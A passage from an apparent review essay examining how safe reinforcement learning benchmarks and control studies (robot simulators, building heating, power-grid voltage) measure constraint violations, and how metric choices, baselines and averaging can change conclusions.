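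The results for overshoot during training differ from those for the finished policies. When a simulated humanoid had to run without exceeding a speed limit, P3O finished with an average cost of 19.3, which was within the cost limit. Its overshoot during training was more than 1, so it exceeded the cost limit by an average of more than 25 per episode. P3O had the largest overshoot on almost every task at the easiest level, although it won more tasks overall than any other algorithm.

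### Extremes, and a filter that removes them

The documentation for OmniSafe, a widely used software library for safe reinforcement learning, examines the spread of costs more closely than most benchmarks do. Its *Case Study* compares algorithms by their largest violation and by how often an episode's cost stays below the limit during training. PPO-Lagrangian's worst violations were large, and the PID version reduced them markedly.

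The graphs leave out data points more than three standard deviations from the mean. Suppose a policy has a cost of 10 in 99% of episodes and 1,000 in the other 1%. The mean is 19.9 and the standard deviation is 98.5, so the filter discards every cost above about 315. This removes all the catastrophic episodes and leaves only costs of 10. When costs take only two values and the higher one occurs in a fraction p of episodes, the higher value lies √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above the mean, which is more than three whenever p is below 10%. A filter applied to such a policy's own costs would therefore remove any catastrophe rarer than one episode in ten, however severe.

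Ji and colleagues also measure the spread of costs during training by sorting them into bands from "Strongly Safe" to "Strongly Unsafe". PPO-Lagrangian spent more of its training in these two extreme bands than CPO, whose costs stayed closer to the limit. An average would have combined PPO-Lagrangian's very safe and very unsafe periods.

### What the benchmarks publish

| Benchmark or library | Raw costs | Severity | Duration | Tails | Training runs per result |
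|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | Graphs for every task | No | Total unsafe steps only | No | 3 |
| GUARD | Tables for every task | No separate measure | No separate measure | No | Not stated in the main text |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Tables for every task | No separate measure | No separate measure | Bands of cost during training | At least 3 |
| DSRL, as Keswani and colleagues use it | Multiply the score by the limit | No separate measure | No separate measure | No | 3 |
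| OmniSafe's case study | Graphs for four tasks | No separate measure | No separate measure | Yes, after removing outliers | 5 |
| CRAX | Tables for every task | Part of the cost on some tasks | No separate measure | No | 10 |

Raw costs are available for all six benchmarks, so a careful reader can usually avoid relying on the normalised scores. None reports the length of the longest violation or the CVaR of cost per episode. CRAX could add CVaR without further testing, because Tomilin and colleagues test each of ten networks in 128 episodes, and the worst 5% of those 1,280 episodes contains 64. Ji and colleagues run only ten evaluations per network, and Keswani and colleagues run 20 episodes, so their worst 5% would contain one to three episodes.

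Most of the benchmarks also use too few training runs to tell apart costs near the limit. Tomilin and colleagues trained each algorithm 20 times on each of their easiest tasks and calculated how the 95% confidence interval narrows as runs are added. Averaged over rewards and costs, the interval extended about 90% of the mean on either side with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. At 40%, an average cost of 25 would have an interval from 15 to 35, far too wide to tell 24.9 from 25.1. On two tasks the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first three happened to give similar results, so a narrow interval from three runs may be misleading. On the hardest tasks, the interval extended about 30% on either side even with ten runs.

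Scores from different versions of a benchmark are not interchangeable either. Tomilin and colleagues based several of their tasks on Safety-Gymnasium but made the navigation tasks harder, with denser hazards, and they warn that scores on these tasks are not comparable with published scores.

### Whether the limits relate to harm

None of these benchmarks derives its cost limit from an estimate of injury or damage. Ray and colleagues call the limit, d, a hyperparameter, a setting that the experimenter chooses, and leave the choice to the designer of each system. Their value of 25 became a convention, and later researchers apply it to tasks where it means different things.

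CRAX sets a cost limit of 25 per episode, whether an episode lasts 200 steps (a robot arm) or 2,000 (the running humanoid). If each unsafe step cost 1, the arm could be unsafe for 12.5% of the time but the humanoid for only 1.25%. But the cost of an unsafe step also varies. Exceeding a speed limit has a fixed cost by default, while a walking robot that enters a hazard zone incurs a cost proportional to the square of its depth in the zone. A hundred steps spent a tenth of the way to the centre of a zone therefore cost the same as one step at the centre.

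Tomilin and colleagues set the speed limits in CRAX at 100%, 75% and 50% of the speed that each robot reaches when it ignores safety. At the easiest level, the limit is 2.62 metres per second for the ant-like robot and 0.74 for the one-legged hopper. This makes the tasks comparably hard for different bodies, but it doesn't account for a robot's mass or what it might hit, which both affect how much harm a collision does at a given speed.

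Arbitrary limits are defensible in a benchmark that only tests whether an algorithm can keep to a limit. An algorithm that holds its cost at 25 might also hold it at whatever value an engineer later derives from an analysis of harm. Tomilin and colleagues' results offer some support for this, since PPO-Lagrangian adapted reliably to limits of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the limit to 15 lowered reward by more than loosening it to 35 raised it. But success in this range is weak evidence that an algorithm can meet a limit of zero. That limit is often the relevant one for collisions, and the constrained algorithms in Zhao and colleagues' tests had difficulty meeting it.

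*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) presents nine planning and scheduling tasks from industry, with constraints such as the capacity of a storage tank, the quality specification of a fuel blend and the rate at which a power station can change its output. A plant operator would recognise what breaching one of these constraints means, so the violations are closer to real consequences than a step into an imaginary hazard zone.

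The total cost is still hard to interpret. In the chemical scheduling tasks, the simulator trims an impossible order, such as a batch larger than the stock of ingredients allows, and penalizes the controller for the difference between the requested and feasible amounts. The total adds these penalties for blocked requests to penalties for breaches that occurred, such as overfull tanks. It therefore has no natural unit, and any limit on it would be difficult to justify. A Pareto comparison needs no limit, but it still depends on how the penalties are weighted.

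Whether a failure counts against safety or performance also varies by task. In Ramanujam and colleagues' task on planning new power stations, unmet electricity demand adds to the safety cost. In their task on switching existing generators on and off, it reduces the reward instead. A controller could therefore leave customers without power in the second task and still have a safety cost of zero.

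## Simulation experiments in which the measure changes the verdict

Robot benchmarks usually score a policy by how often it completes the task. A robot can therefore get a perfect score for putting a bowl on a plate even if it shoves a nearby box off the table on the way. *SafeVLA-Bench* adds safety checks to two existing collections of simulated tasks, LIBERO (on a tabletop) and RoboCasa-365 (in a kitchen), without changing the tasks. The policies are vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

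The suite has eight checks. Its limits include 200 N for contact forces, 5 mm for the movement of an object the robot should leave alone, and 15 degrees for the tilt of an object it is carrying. Any contact between two parts of the arm is also a violation. Each check applies only to tasks where it makes sense, so a robot may tilt a wine bottle to slide it into a rack. An episode is unsafe if the robot fails any check that applies.

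Eighteen policies each ran 800 tabletop episodes. Fifteen of them succeeded in more than 90% of episodes, yet 18% to 28% of all their episodes, successful or not, were unsafe. Nine policies each ran 900 kitchen episodes, and 38% to 56% of their successful episodes were unsafe. Among successful episodes only, the average unsafe share was 20% on the tabletop and 46% in the kitchen.

These figures depend heavily on the force limit. An average of 22% of tabletop episodes were unsafe with a limit of 200 N, but the share would be 39% at 100 N and 13% at 500 N. The order of the policies also changes, and at 500 N none of the five groups of tasks kept the same outright safest policy. Duration matters too, because a typical force violation on the tabletop lasted a single control step of 50 milliseconds. Counting only violations that last at least two steps removes 64% of them and lowers the range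 for the fifteen successful policies to between 10% and 22%.

### The fewest unsafe successes and the third-worst severity

To measure how far a robot exceeds a limit, the suite uses a Violation Severity Index. Each violation gets a depth between 0 and 1:

$$d = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\max(0,\; x - L)}{s - L}\right)$$

Here x is the worst value in the episode, L is the limit and s is a level the researchers chose as clearly severe. For contact forces, L is 200 N and s is 400 N, so a peak of 250 N scores 0.25 and a peak of 400 N or more scores 1. Contact between parts of the arm has no depth, so it always scores 1. Each episode gets the score of its deepest violation, and the index is the average score over all episodes, including safe ones, which score 0.

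The table shows four of the tabletop policies.

| Policy | Successes, out of 800 | Unsafe successes | Unsafe failures | Severity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-7B | 555 | 86 | 95 | 0.174 |
| π0-FAST | 693 | 120 | 106 | 0.214 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 754 | 192 | 32 | 0.169 |
| VLA-Adapter | 781 | 136 | 8 | 0.104 |

OpenVLA-7B had the fewest unsafe successes of all eighteen policies, at 10.8% of episodes. It also had the fewest successes, and more than half of its unsafe episodes were failures, which this measure does not count. In one group of tasks, where the robot puts groceries in a basket, none of its 139 successes was unsafe, but 29 of its 61 failures were.

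The severity index includes failed episodes, and OpenVLA-7B had the third-worst score, 0.174. Much of that ranking comes from giving self-contact the maximum score of 1. The robot's arm touched itself in 57 episodes, all failures, which contributed 0.071 to the index. Almost none of these episodes broke any other limit, so without the self-contact check the index would be at most about 0.11, close to VLA-Adapter's 0.104, the best of the eighteen.

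The index also gives quite different events the same score. Pushing an object 10 mm out of place scores 1, and so does an impact of 400 N. The researchers acknowledge that equal scores do not mean equal harm.

The measures disagreed in the same way in the kitchen. The policy π0 had the fewest unsafe successes, at 12.3% of episodes, but the worst severity index, at 0.318. It succeeded in only 32% of episodes. An operator has to pay for damage whether or not the robot finishes the job, so counting only unsafe successes makes a policy that often fails look safer than it is. The count is still useful for finding violations that a success rate hides.

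### One improvement stated in three ways

The researchers also used the safety checks to retrain a policy called π0.5. They recorded 1,600 attempts at ten tabletop tasks and formed 607 pairs in which both attempts started from the same position and succeeded, but only one was safe. They used direct preference optimization to train the policy to favour the safe attempt in each pair. The share of safe episodes in a 200-episode test rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs.

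| Way of stating the result | Figure |
|---|---|
| Relative reduction in unsafe episodes | 39% |
| Absolute reduction | 5.8 percentage points |
| Residual violation rate | 9.2% of episodes, or about one in eleven |

The success rate barely changed, falling from 99.5% to 98.7%, so abandoned tasks do not explain the retrained policy's improvement in safety. However, the improvement varied considerably across the three runs, which left 5.5%, 10.5% and 11.5% of episodes unsafe, relative reductions of 63%, 30% and 23%. A developer who published only the best run could claim a reduction more than one and a half times the average.

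The residual rate of 9.2% applies only to this test. The suite's main evaluation used the same ten tasks with different starting positions and a shorter time limit, and there the original π0.5 was unsafe in 24.5% of episodes, compared with 15.0% here. If the 39% reduction carried over to those conditions, about 15% of episodes would still be unsafe.

Frequency and severity also moved in opposite directions under another retraining method, in which the policy imitated a random selection of its own safe successes. The share of unsafe episodes fell from 15.0% to 14.0%, but the severity index rose from 0.107 to 0.113. The fall amounts to two episodes in a single training run, so it may be due to chance. A developer could still report this result as a small improvement or a small deterioration, depending on the measure.

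### Violations per opportunity

Besides violations per opportunity, Huang and colleagues calculate unsafe time per opportunity, which is the total time in violation divided by the number of situations where a safety rule applies.

The experiments tested five policies on 50 kitchen tasks and seven on 40 tabletop tasks, with 50 episodes per task. The rules cover sequences of events as well as single moments. For example, a robot must hold an object securely until releasing it, and after touching raw food it must not touch clean items until it has sanitised its gripper. A program checks the rules at every step. After a violation, it waits for the robot to recover and then resumes checking, so it can count several violations in one episode.

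In the kitchen, 29% to 42% of each policy's episodes contained a violation, compared with 3% to 27% on the tabletop. On the tabletop, policies that succeeded more often had fewer violations per opportunity (correlation −0.99). In the kitchen, they tended to have more (correlation +0.66), but with only five policies this result was not statistically significant. Failed episodes had between 1.7 and 7 times as many violations per opportunity as successful ones.

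The choice of measure also changed which hazard looked worst. In the kitchen, unwanted contact had by far the most opportunities for violation, with 8 to 19 per episode compared with about two for letting go of an object, but the two hazards had similar violation rates per opportunity. Contamination was worst by duration, because a violation continues until the robot sanitises its gripper.

Task length also affected the measures differently. The share of kitchen episodes with a violation rose from 12% for the simplest tasks to 60% for the longest. Part of this increase came from the larger number of opportunities for a violation, but the violation rate per opportunity also rose, from about 3% to 7.5%. Unsafe time per opportunity, as a share of the episode, fell. A developer could report that the robots became more safe or less safe on longer tasks, depending on the measure.

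Dividing violations by opportunities has a weakness when the robot creates the opportunities itself. Huang and colleagues count each unintended contact as an opportunity and record a violation if the contact persists. If the same share of contacts persists, a robot that bumps into twice as many things has twice as many violations but the same violation rate. Failing policies do create extra opportunities through repeated grasps and accidental contact.

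Three versions of one policy, GR00T N1.5, differed only in their training data, and their success rates ranged from 18% to 55%. The most successful version had 26% fewer violations than the least successful, but it also had 26% fewer opportunities for them, so the rate of violations per opportunity stayed at about 5%. Huang and colleagues conclude that training had not made the policy more reliable at each opportunity. However, a quarter fewer violations is a real improvement for the kitchen's owner, and avoiding needless contact is part of handling objects well.

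The monitoring program appears to raise few false alarms. It flagged 0.73% of the rule checks on human demonstrations in the kitchen, compared with 6.6% for the policies. A human reviewer confirmed all 81 violations it flagged in the demonstrations from both simulators. The evidence that it catches every violation is weaker, because the reviewer examined only 19 cases in which it had found none.

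### Inactivity that looks like safety

A robot that stalls before its first grasp cannot drop or spill anything or put a plate in an occupied microwave. It commits few violations because few of the safety rules ever applied. Dividing violations by the opportunities to commit them helps only partly, because a robot that attempts just the first, easy step gets a rate based on that step alone. Huang and colleagues use human demonstrations as the reference for calculating the share of a task's safety rules that the robot triggered, which helps to reveal such cases. If that share is low, a low violation rate is weak evidence of how the robot would handle the rest of the task.

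Huang and colleagues also tried telling a policy to be careful. With an ordinary instruction, it succeeded in 43.9% of episodes and had a violation in 71.8%. Adding a short statement that put safety ahead of success lowered these figures to 26.4% and 69.4%. A longer addition, which listed specific precautions, lowered them to 6.9% and 65.1%, eliminating 84% of the successes but only 9% of the unsafe episodes. They call this test exploratory, and elsewhere they give different figures for what appears to be the same policy (54.7% success and violations in 35.5% of episodes), so the comparison between instructions is more informative than the rates themselves.

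Checking for inactivity can be simple. *SafeVLA-Bench* counts the episodes in which the robot never touches anything. There were no such episodes in 70 of the 81 combinations of policy and task group, and they made up at most 7.2% of episodes in the others, so inactivity does not explain the benchmark's safety scores.

It may explain part of the gain that Tetteh and Fleming found in heavy traffic when they added CLIP scores to a Lagrangian algorithm. They tested each trained network in 50 episodes and counted an episode as a catastrophe if its cost was more than four times the limit.

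| Setting | Training runs per method | Catastrophes without CLIP | Catastrophes with CLIP | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +18.7 (+5.3 to +35.3) |
| Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | +2.0 (−8.8 to +14.0) |
| Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −12.2 (−21.8 to −3.2) |

Whether CLIP helped overall depends on how one averages the settings. If one pools all 900 episodes for each method, the rate falls from 27.1% to 24.0%, because more than half of the episodes came from the hard setting. If one weights the three settings equally, the rate rises from 23.9% to 26.7%.

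Even in the hard setting, the policies with CLIP were often less active. In 28.6% of their episodes, the car incurred no cost but earned hardly any reward, compared with 5.2% without CLIP. None of these episodes can be a catastrophe. Leaving them out gives catastrophe rates of about 27% with CLIP and 33% without it, which shrinks the relative reduction from 39% to about 18%. This correction is rough, because some of those cars may have been right to wait. The average return also improved with CLIP, from −653 to −468, so the policies did not simply trade reward for safety.

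The size of the gain is also uncertain because results varied between training runs. Tetteh and Fleming trained a second set of networks with the same settings, and its catastrophe rate in the hard setting differed from the first set's by 8.2 points, two thirds of the reported improvement. In their race-car task, they also found no sign that CLIP detected approaching collisions. Its scores, including the one for resemblance to a crash, were lower on average shortly before contact than at other times. They did not make this comparison in the traffic simulator, so the cause of the improvement there is unknown.

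### Comparing agents that perform equally well

One way to avoid mistaking inactivity for safety is to compare agents with similar average returns. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, did this in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources, finds food and fights monsters. In their main test, killing a harmless creature such as a cow counts as a violation. Cows are easy food, so the agent has an incentive to kill them, but it can also live by farming.

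Singh and colleagues compared the creatures before and after every step and counted each death. The game's own records would have understated the harm. Craftax sets a flag when the agent first kills a given type of creature in an episode, and later kills of that type do not change it, so an agent that kills ten cows gets the same record as one that kills a single cow. If the count can only be 0 or 1, its average m also determines its standard deviation, √(m(1 − m)), so two agents with the same average cannot differ in how unevenly they spread their violations.

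The agents were trained with several methods, using three training runs for each setting. One method gives the agent credit for its return only while it stays within a violation budget for the episode. A Lagrangian method limits the average number of violations across episodes, and a third subtracts a fixed penalty for each violation. The table compares agents with similar returns, each over about 2,400 episodes.

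| Training method | Average return | Episodes with any kill | Episodes with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of one kill per episode | 34.2 | 56% | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 48% | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed penalty | 35.3 | 76% | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The agent with the budget had the fewest kills in its worst episodes, but the Lagrangian agent had fewer episodes with any kill. Out of every hundred episodes, the budget agent had eight more with at least one kill than the Lagrangian agent, and about one fewer with a second kill. The budget agent is therefore better only if a second kill is more than roughly nine times as bad as a first.

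Singh and colleagues argue for judging each episode separately because good conduct in one does not undo harm in another. This is a good reason not to let clean episodes offset bad ones, but a weaker reason to ignore a kill because it was the only one in its episode, as a budget of one kill per episode largely does. The agent with that budget stayed within its limit in 99.6% of episodes and still killed a creature in more than half of them. An agent with a budget of zero killed in fewer than 1% of episodes and had a return of 30.9, compared with 37.1 for an unrestricted agent.

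The gap between the methods was wider in a second test, which limited how much wood the agent could harvest. At a return of about 34.5, the worst tenth of episodes averaged 1.14 violations for the budget agent and 3.73 for the Lagrangian one. That result is less reliable because one training run collapsed. A third test, on attacking distant monsters, showed no clear difference between the methods because even the unrestricted agent almost never broke the rule.

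### Short violations with a high total

An earlier study focused on how long violations last during training. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, argue that one long violation is more dangerous than several brief ones with the same total cost. Their measure is the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC:

$$\text{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\max_{\tau \in D} \frac{D_\tau}{T_\tau}\right]$$

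For each episode τ in a batch D, the measure divides the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, D_τ, by the episode's length, T_τ. It then takes the highest ratio in each batch of training episodes and averages these over batches. In the experiments, Eckel and colleagues averaged only the worst 10% of batches, separately for each third of training.

They designed a small task, Circle2D, in which a point earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre of a forbidden circle. The best legal position is at the end of a corridor that cuts into the circle from the far side. They also used existing tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, including PointCircle1. Each result is an average over three training runs.

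| Task and algorithm | EMCC, first third | EMCC, last third | Average cost per training step | Final cost per episode | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle2D-1, CPO | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 7.0 | 5 |
| Circle2D-1, SAC-Lag | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 3.3 | 5 |
| PointCircle1, TRPO-Lag | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 74.7 | 25 |
| PointCircle1, SAC-Lag | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 182.4 | 25 |

In Circle2D-1, SAC-Lag (a Lagrangian algorithm) finished with less than half of CPO's cost and met the limit, which CPO did not. But SAC-Lag had longer violations than CPO in every third of training. Someone who plans to train in simulation and deploy only the finished policy would choose SAC-Lag, while someone who has to train on a physical robot might prefer CPO. The average cost per training step also favours CPO, so EMCC was not needed to see this difference.

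Violation duration can be a misleading measure of safety in PointCircle1, where SAC-Lag had shorter violations than TRPO-Lag but more of them. Late in training, SAC-Lag's longest violations were little more than a third as long as TRPO-Lag's, relative to episode length, which Eckel and colleagues present as evidence of safer exploration. But SAC-Lag's average cost per training step was about twice TRPO-Lag's, and its final policy had a cost of 182, compared with 75 for TRPO-Lag and a limit of 25.

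A policy can also get a good EMCC by taking a short cut through the forbidden area. On another level of Circle2D, TRPO-Lag learned to take the shortest path, straight through the circle. It finished with a cost of exactly 9, almost twice the limit, in episodes of up to 50 steps. Yet its EMCC in the last third of training was 0.18 (9 divided by 50), the lowest of the five algorithms. SAC-LB's final policy had no violations, but its EMCC over the same period was 0.57 because it was still exploring.

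The comparison between algorithms is also uneven. CPO and TRPO-Lag collected 10 or 20 episodes in each batch, while SAC-Lag collected one, and a maximum tends to rise with the number of episodes. This puts CPO at a disadvantage, so its shorter violations in Circle2D-1 are more convincing than they look in the table. In PointCircle1, the larger batches may account for some of TRPO-Lag's longer violations.

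Dividing by episode length can also correct for episodes that end early. In one task, a one-legged robot hops under a speed limit, and the episode ends if it falls. Early in training, TRPO-Lag had a lower cost per episode than SAC-LB, partly because its episodes were much shorter. But its EMCC was higher, at 0.85 compared with 0.76, so in its worst batches the robot broke the limit for most of the time before it fell.

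### What the simulators leave out

Contact force is the most common violation in *SafeVLA-Bench*'s kitchen tasks and one of the hardest things to simulate. The physics program calculates contact once per step, which smooths out very brief impacts, and part of the resulting force comes from the program's approximations. A simulated 250 N is therefore only a rough guide to the force a physical robot would exert on a cupboard door. The scenes contain no people, heat or liquid, so the suite uses the tilt of a cup as a stand-in for a spill.

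The researchers also ran a trial on a physical arm, which had to pick up groceries and put them in a box. It succeeded in 26 of 40 attempts. In four of the 26, the object slipped or fell before the intended release but still landed in the box, so the success rate alone would not show these errors. With so few attempts, the 95% interval for this share runs from 6% to 34%. The trial covered only two of the eight checks, and one of the researchers judged violations from video. It confirms that unsafe successes happen outside simulation, but the researchers could not use it to test the simulated force violations because the arm had no force sensors.

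A simulator also gives the evaluator information that a physical robot lacks. Huang and colleagues' program reads the exact position of every object and a complete list of contacts. A monitor that relied on cameras and touch sensors would miss some events, so a robot could have fewer recorded violations in a real kitchen without being any safer.

The simulated rates also do not estimate how often violations would occur in use, because researchers choose the tasks, the traffic and the starting positions. Tetteh and Fleming drew their test roads from the same pool as their training roads, so their results do not cover unfamiliar roads. Even within a simulation, the cause of a violation may be unclear. In one kitchen task in *SafeVLA-Bench*, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful episode by all nine policies was unsafe. The counts would be the same whether the policies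 committed avoidable violations or the task required contact that the limits forbid.

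## Buildings, power networks and insulin delivery

Heating engineers, electricity companies and diabetes doctors measured violations in physical units long before anyone trained neural networks to control their systems. A degree too cold or a minute of low blood sugar means the same thing for any controller, so readers can compare a new result with an older one or with a fixed target.

### Kelvin-hours of discomfort

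Kelvin-hours (K h) measure summed exceedance. One kelvin-hour is an hour at one degree Celsius outside the comfort range, or half an hour at two degrees outside it. BOPTEST, a public set of simulated buildings for testing heating and cooling controllers, scores discomfort in kelvin-hours per zone. Comfort standards also use exceedance hours, which count the occupied hours outside the range, however far outside it the temperature is. An evening that is 4 degrees too cold for one hour and one that is 1 degree too cold for four hours both score 4 K h, but the first has one exceedance hour and the second has four.

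In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues tested learned controllers on BOPTEST's model of a house in Brussels, which has a heat pump, underfloor heating and no cooling. The controller sets the heat pump's power every 15 minutes. The family is out from about 07:00 to 20:00 on weekdays, and the comfort range widens while they are away. The researchers compared the learned controllers with the simple feedback controller that comes with the BOPTEST model, in effect a thermostat, and with model predictive control (MPC), which uses a physical model of the house to plan a day ahead and replans at every step. The table gives averages over three two-week periods outside the summer. SAC and DDPG are standard reinforcement learning algorithms, and the weight is the penalty on discomfort relative to energy.

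| Controller | Energy (kWh/m²) | Discomfort (K h) | Reduction in discomfort against the thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 2.50 | 59.1 | |
| MPC, comfort as a constraint | 2.30 | 4.3 | 93% |
| SAC with Lagrangian penalty | 2.81 | 7.5 | 87% |
| DDPG with Lagrangian penalty | 2.76 | 12.7 | 79% |
| SAC, weight 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 | 78% |
| SAC, weight 100 | 3.10 | 3.8 | 94% |

An 87% reduction looks impressive, but the Lagrangian SAC controller left 73% more discomfort than MPC and used 22% more energy.

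The thermostat's schedule makes it a weak baseline. Its setpoint is 0.2 degrees above the current lower limit and it uses no forecast, so it starts heating for the evening only when the limit rises. If the limit rises by 4 degrees at 20:00 and the house warms by one degree an hour, the house is too cold for four hours, a total shortfall of 8 K h. In the experiment, 29.3 of the thermostat's 59.1 K h fell in the two hours after a change of limits. A timer that started the heating earlier could avoid much of this without any learning. If it avoided all 29.3 K h, the learned controller's reduction would drop from 87% to 75%.

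MPC is a much harder baseline to beat, but the comparison is not entirely even. MPC received exact forecasts for the next 24 hours, including the heat given off by people and appliances. The learned controllers were given no forecast of that heat, and the weather at only five points in the next 12 hours. When Liebeskind and colleagues compared weighted versions of the controllers over a range of penalties, MPC usually offered the better trade-off in the two cold periods, while SAC did in the mildest one.

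No controller could have reached zero discomfort in this test, because an episode can begin outside the comfort range and the house has no way to cool down. A more useful measure is how much further discomfort could fall and how much energy that would take. For the whole house, MPC used about 13 kWh more for each kelvin-hour avoided when it moved from a weight of 2 to the constrained version. SAC used about 25 kWh more and DDPG about 75 kWh more. At low weights, avoiding a kelvin-hour took less than 1 kWh. A homeowner can decide whether an hour that is one degree warmer is worth 13 kWh, but could not make that decision from a normalised cost.

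The total adds up all the exceedances, so it doesn't show how the discomfort was distributed. The researchers' results table lists neither the largest deviation nor the number of hours outside the range.

Other BOPTEST results also depend on the built-in controller used for comparison. *ThermoForce* (2026) uses a learned building model in MPC and reports 33% to 84% less discomfort and 4% to 9% less energy use than the built-in controller over three two-week periods. A 33% reduction still leaves two thirds of the built-in controller's discomfort.

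Energy savings need the same scrutiny, because a controller can save energy by letting the house get cold. *Online Identification Can Replace a Floor-Plan Prior on Unseen Buildings* (2026) describes a controller that learns a building's thermal behaviour while it runs. When the researchers refitted two of its constants to BOPTEST, four versions of the controller used between 1% and 32% less energy in two heating scenarios, but discomfort rose to between 1.5 and 3.8 times its previous level. This was a single exploratory run, but publishing only the energy figures would have hidden the increase in discomfort.

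Occupants can also be uncomfortable when a house is at exactly the temperature they chose. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) compared two controllers with a house's usual one. Reinforcement learning saved 20.9% of energy and model predictive control saved 18.1%, with 95% intervals of roughly 3% to 38% and 4% to 31%, so the trial does not show which saves more. The occupants could fill in a survey whenever they felt uncomfortable, and they did so three times in 30 days of reinforcement learning. Two of those times, the house was at 18 °C, the temperature they had chosen, so a measure of deviation from that setting would record zero kelvin-hours for both complaints.

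### What a 95% voltage rule allows

EN 50160 is the European standard for the voltage that customers can expect from a public electricity network. *Towards Voltage Quality Regulation in Europe* (2007), a paper by the European energy regulators' group ERGEG, describes the standard's main rule. Meters average the voltage over ten-minute periods, and at least 95% of these averages must be within 10% of the nominal value. For low-voltage customers, such as households, the voltage must also stay between 15% below and 10% above nominal at all times.

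At the usual 230 volts, the normal band runs from 207 to 253 V and the absolute minimum is 195.5 V. A week contains 1,008 ten-minute averages, so 50 of them, or 8 hours and 20 minutes, may lie between 195.5 and 207 V. The 95% rule does not limit when in the week they occur, so a house's supply could comply even if its voltage were low for 70 minutes every evening or for one whole night a week.

Averaging also smooths out short extremes. If the voltage is 230 V for nine minutes and 300 V for one, the ten-minute average is about 238 V (engineers average the squares of the voltage), well within the band. ERGEG wanted separate requirements for such surges. It also wanted the 95% raised, preferably to 100% of normal operation, because it considered more than eight hours a week outside the band too much. Some respondents to its consultation worried about the cost of upgrading networks. Of the 27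 responses, 14 came from electricity companies or their associations and only one from customers, so ERGEG warned that the process could overestimate the costs and underestimate the benefits.

The standard's current text is the 2022 edition, amended in 2025. BSI's *Voltage characteristics of electricity supplied by public electricity networks* (2025), the British version, does not list the 95% rule among the significant changes since the 2010 edition. The standard does not apply during exceptional weather, industrial action or temporary arrangements after a fault. The voltage will occasionally go beyond the stated values even in normal operation, according to SIST's *Voltage characteristics of electricity supplied by public distribution networks* (2023), the Slovenian version.

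### How studies of learned voltage control count violations

Many researchers count violations over a whole network, while EN 50160 applies to each customer's connection. In *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation*, Akter and Nazaripouya (2026) trained a policy to switch capacitors and control batteries on a simulated 13-node network. During training, a program that imitated a human operator corrected actions that would have broken the voltage limits. The researchers switched this program off for the final test of 50 episodes with 24 control intervals each.

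They measured the share of all voltage readings that were more than 5% from nominal. Their percentages correspond to whole numbers of readings if the network has 38 measuring points, for a total of 45,600 readings.

| Policy | Readings outside the limits | Share of readings | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1,288 | 2.82% | 7.5% |
| SAC | 222 | 0.49% | 5.8% |
| SAC with Lagrangian penalty | 185 | 0.41% | 6.1% |
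| Policy trained with rule-based corrections | 166 | 0.36% | 5.7% |
| Policy trained with the imitated operator | 0 | 0% | 4.9% |

A share of 0.41% could conceal a serious problem for one customer. If all 185 readings came from the same measuring point, that point would be outside the limits 15% of the time, three times the 5% that a 95% rule allows. The table does not show where the violations occurred or how long they lasted.

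The choice of band matters even more. No policy's voltage deviated more than 7.5% from nominal, so all five would have had zero violations under EN 50160's 10% band, and the new policy's 100% reduction would be undefined. Under the 5% band, the new policy had no violations, but its largest deviation was 4.9%. If the 50 episodes were independent, up to 5.8% of future episodes could still contain a violation.

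*PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in a benchmark of power-system tasks. In one task, twelve batteries, solar inverters and flexible loads support the voltage on a network with 141 nodes. Each episode covers a day in half-hour steps. With an allowed voltage band of 6% either side of nominal, the network had no violations even when the devices did nothing, so no controller could do better. The researchers then narrowed the band to 4% without changing any controller's behaviour.

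| Controller | Unsafe steps per day, out of 48 | Reduction against no control |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 8.73 | |
| Learned, with Lagrangian penalty | 7.94 | 9% |
| Droop control | 5.97 | 32% |
| Learned, with fixed penalty | 4.91 | 44% |

Droop control is a simple rule by which each device reacts to the voltage at its own connection. The better learned policy had 18% fewer unsafe steps than droop control, not 44% fewer. About two and a half unsafe hours a day remained.

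A learned controller did far better in another of the benchmark's tasks, in which it can reduce or postpone the demand of six flexible loads. Pan and colleagues counted a violation for each node outside the 6% band at each step. Over 250 simulated days, their figures imply about 2,480 violations with no control, 845 with droop control and four with PPO, a 99.8% reduction from no control. However, PPO also cut about 17 MWh of customers' demand per day, compared with less than 1 MWh for droop control, and the violation count does not include that loss of service.

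In a third task from the benchmark, the controller decides which of 54 power stations to run. Ordinary PPO overloaded at least one transmission line in 35.5% of steps. The Lagrangian version lowered this to 5.9%, a reduction of 83%, but that was still worse than the 3.5% achieved by running every station. Running every station cost £4.34 million per day, compared with £3.50 million for the Lagrangian policy, so the learned policy may still be the better choice if an operator can tolerate the extra overloads.

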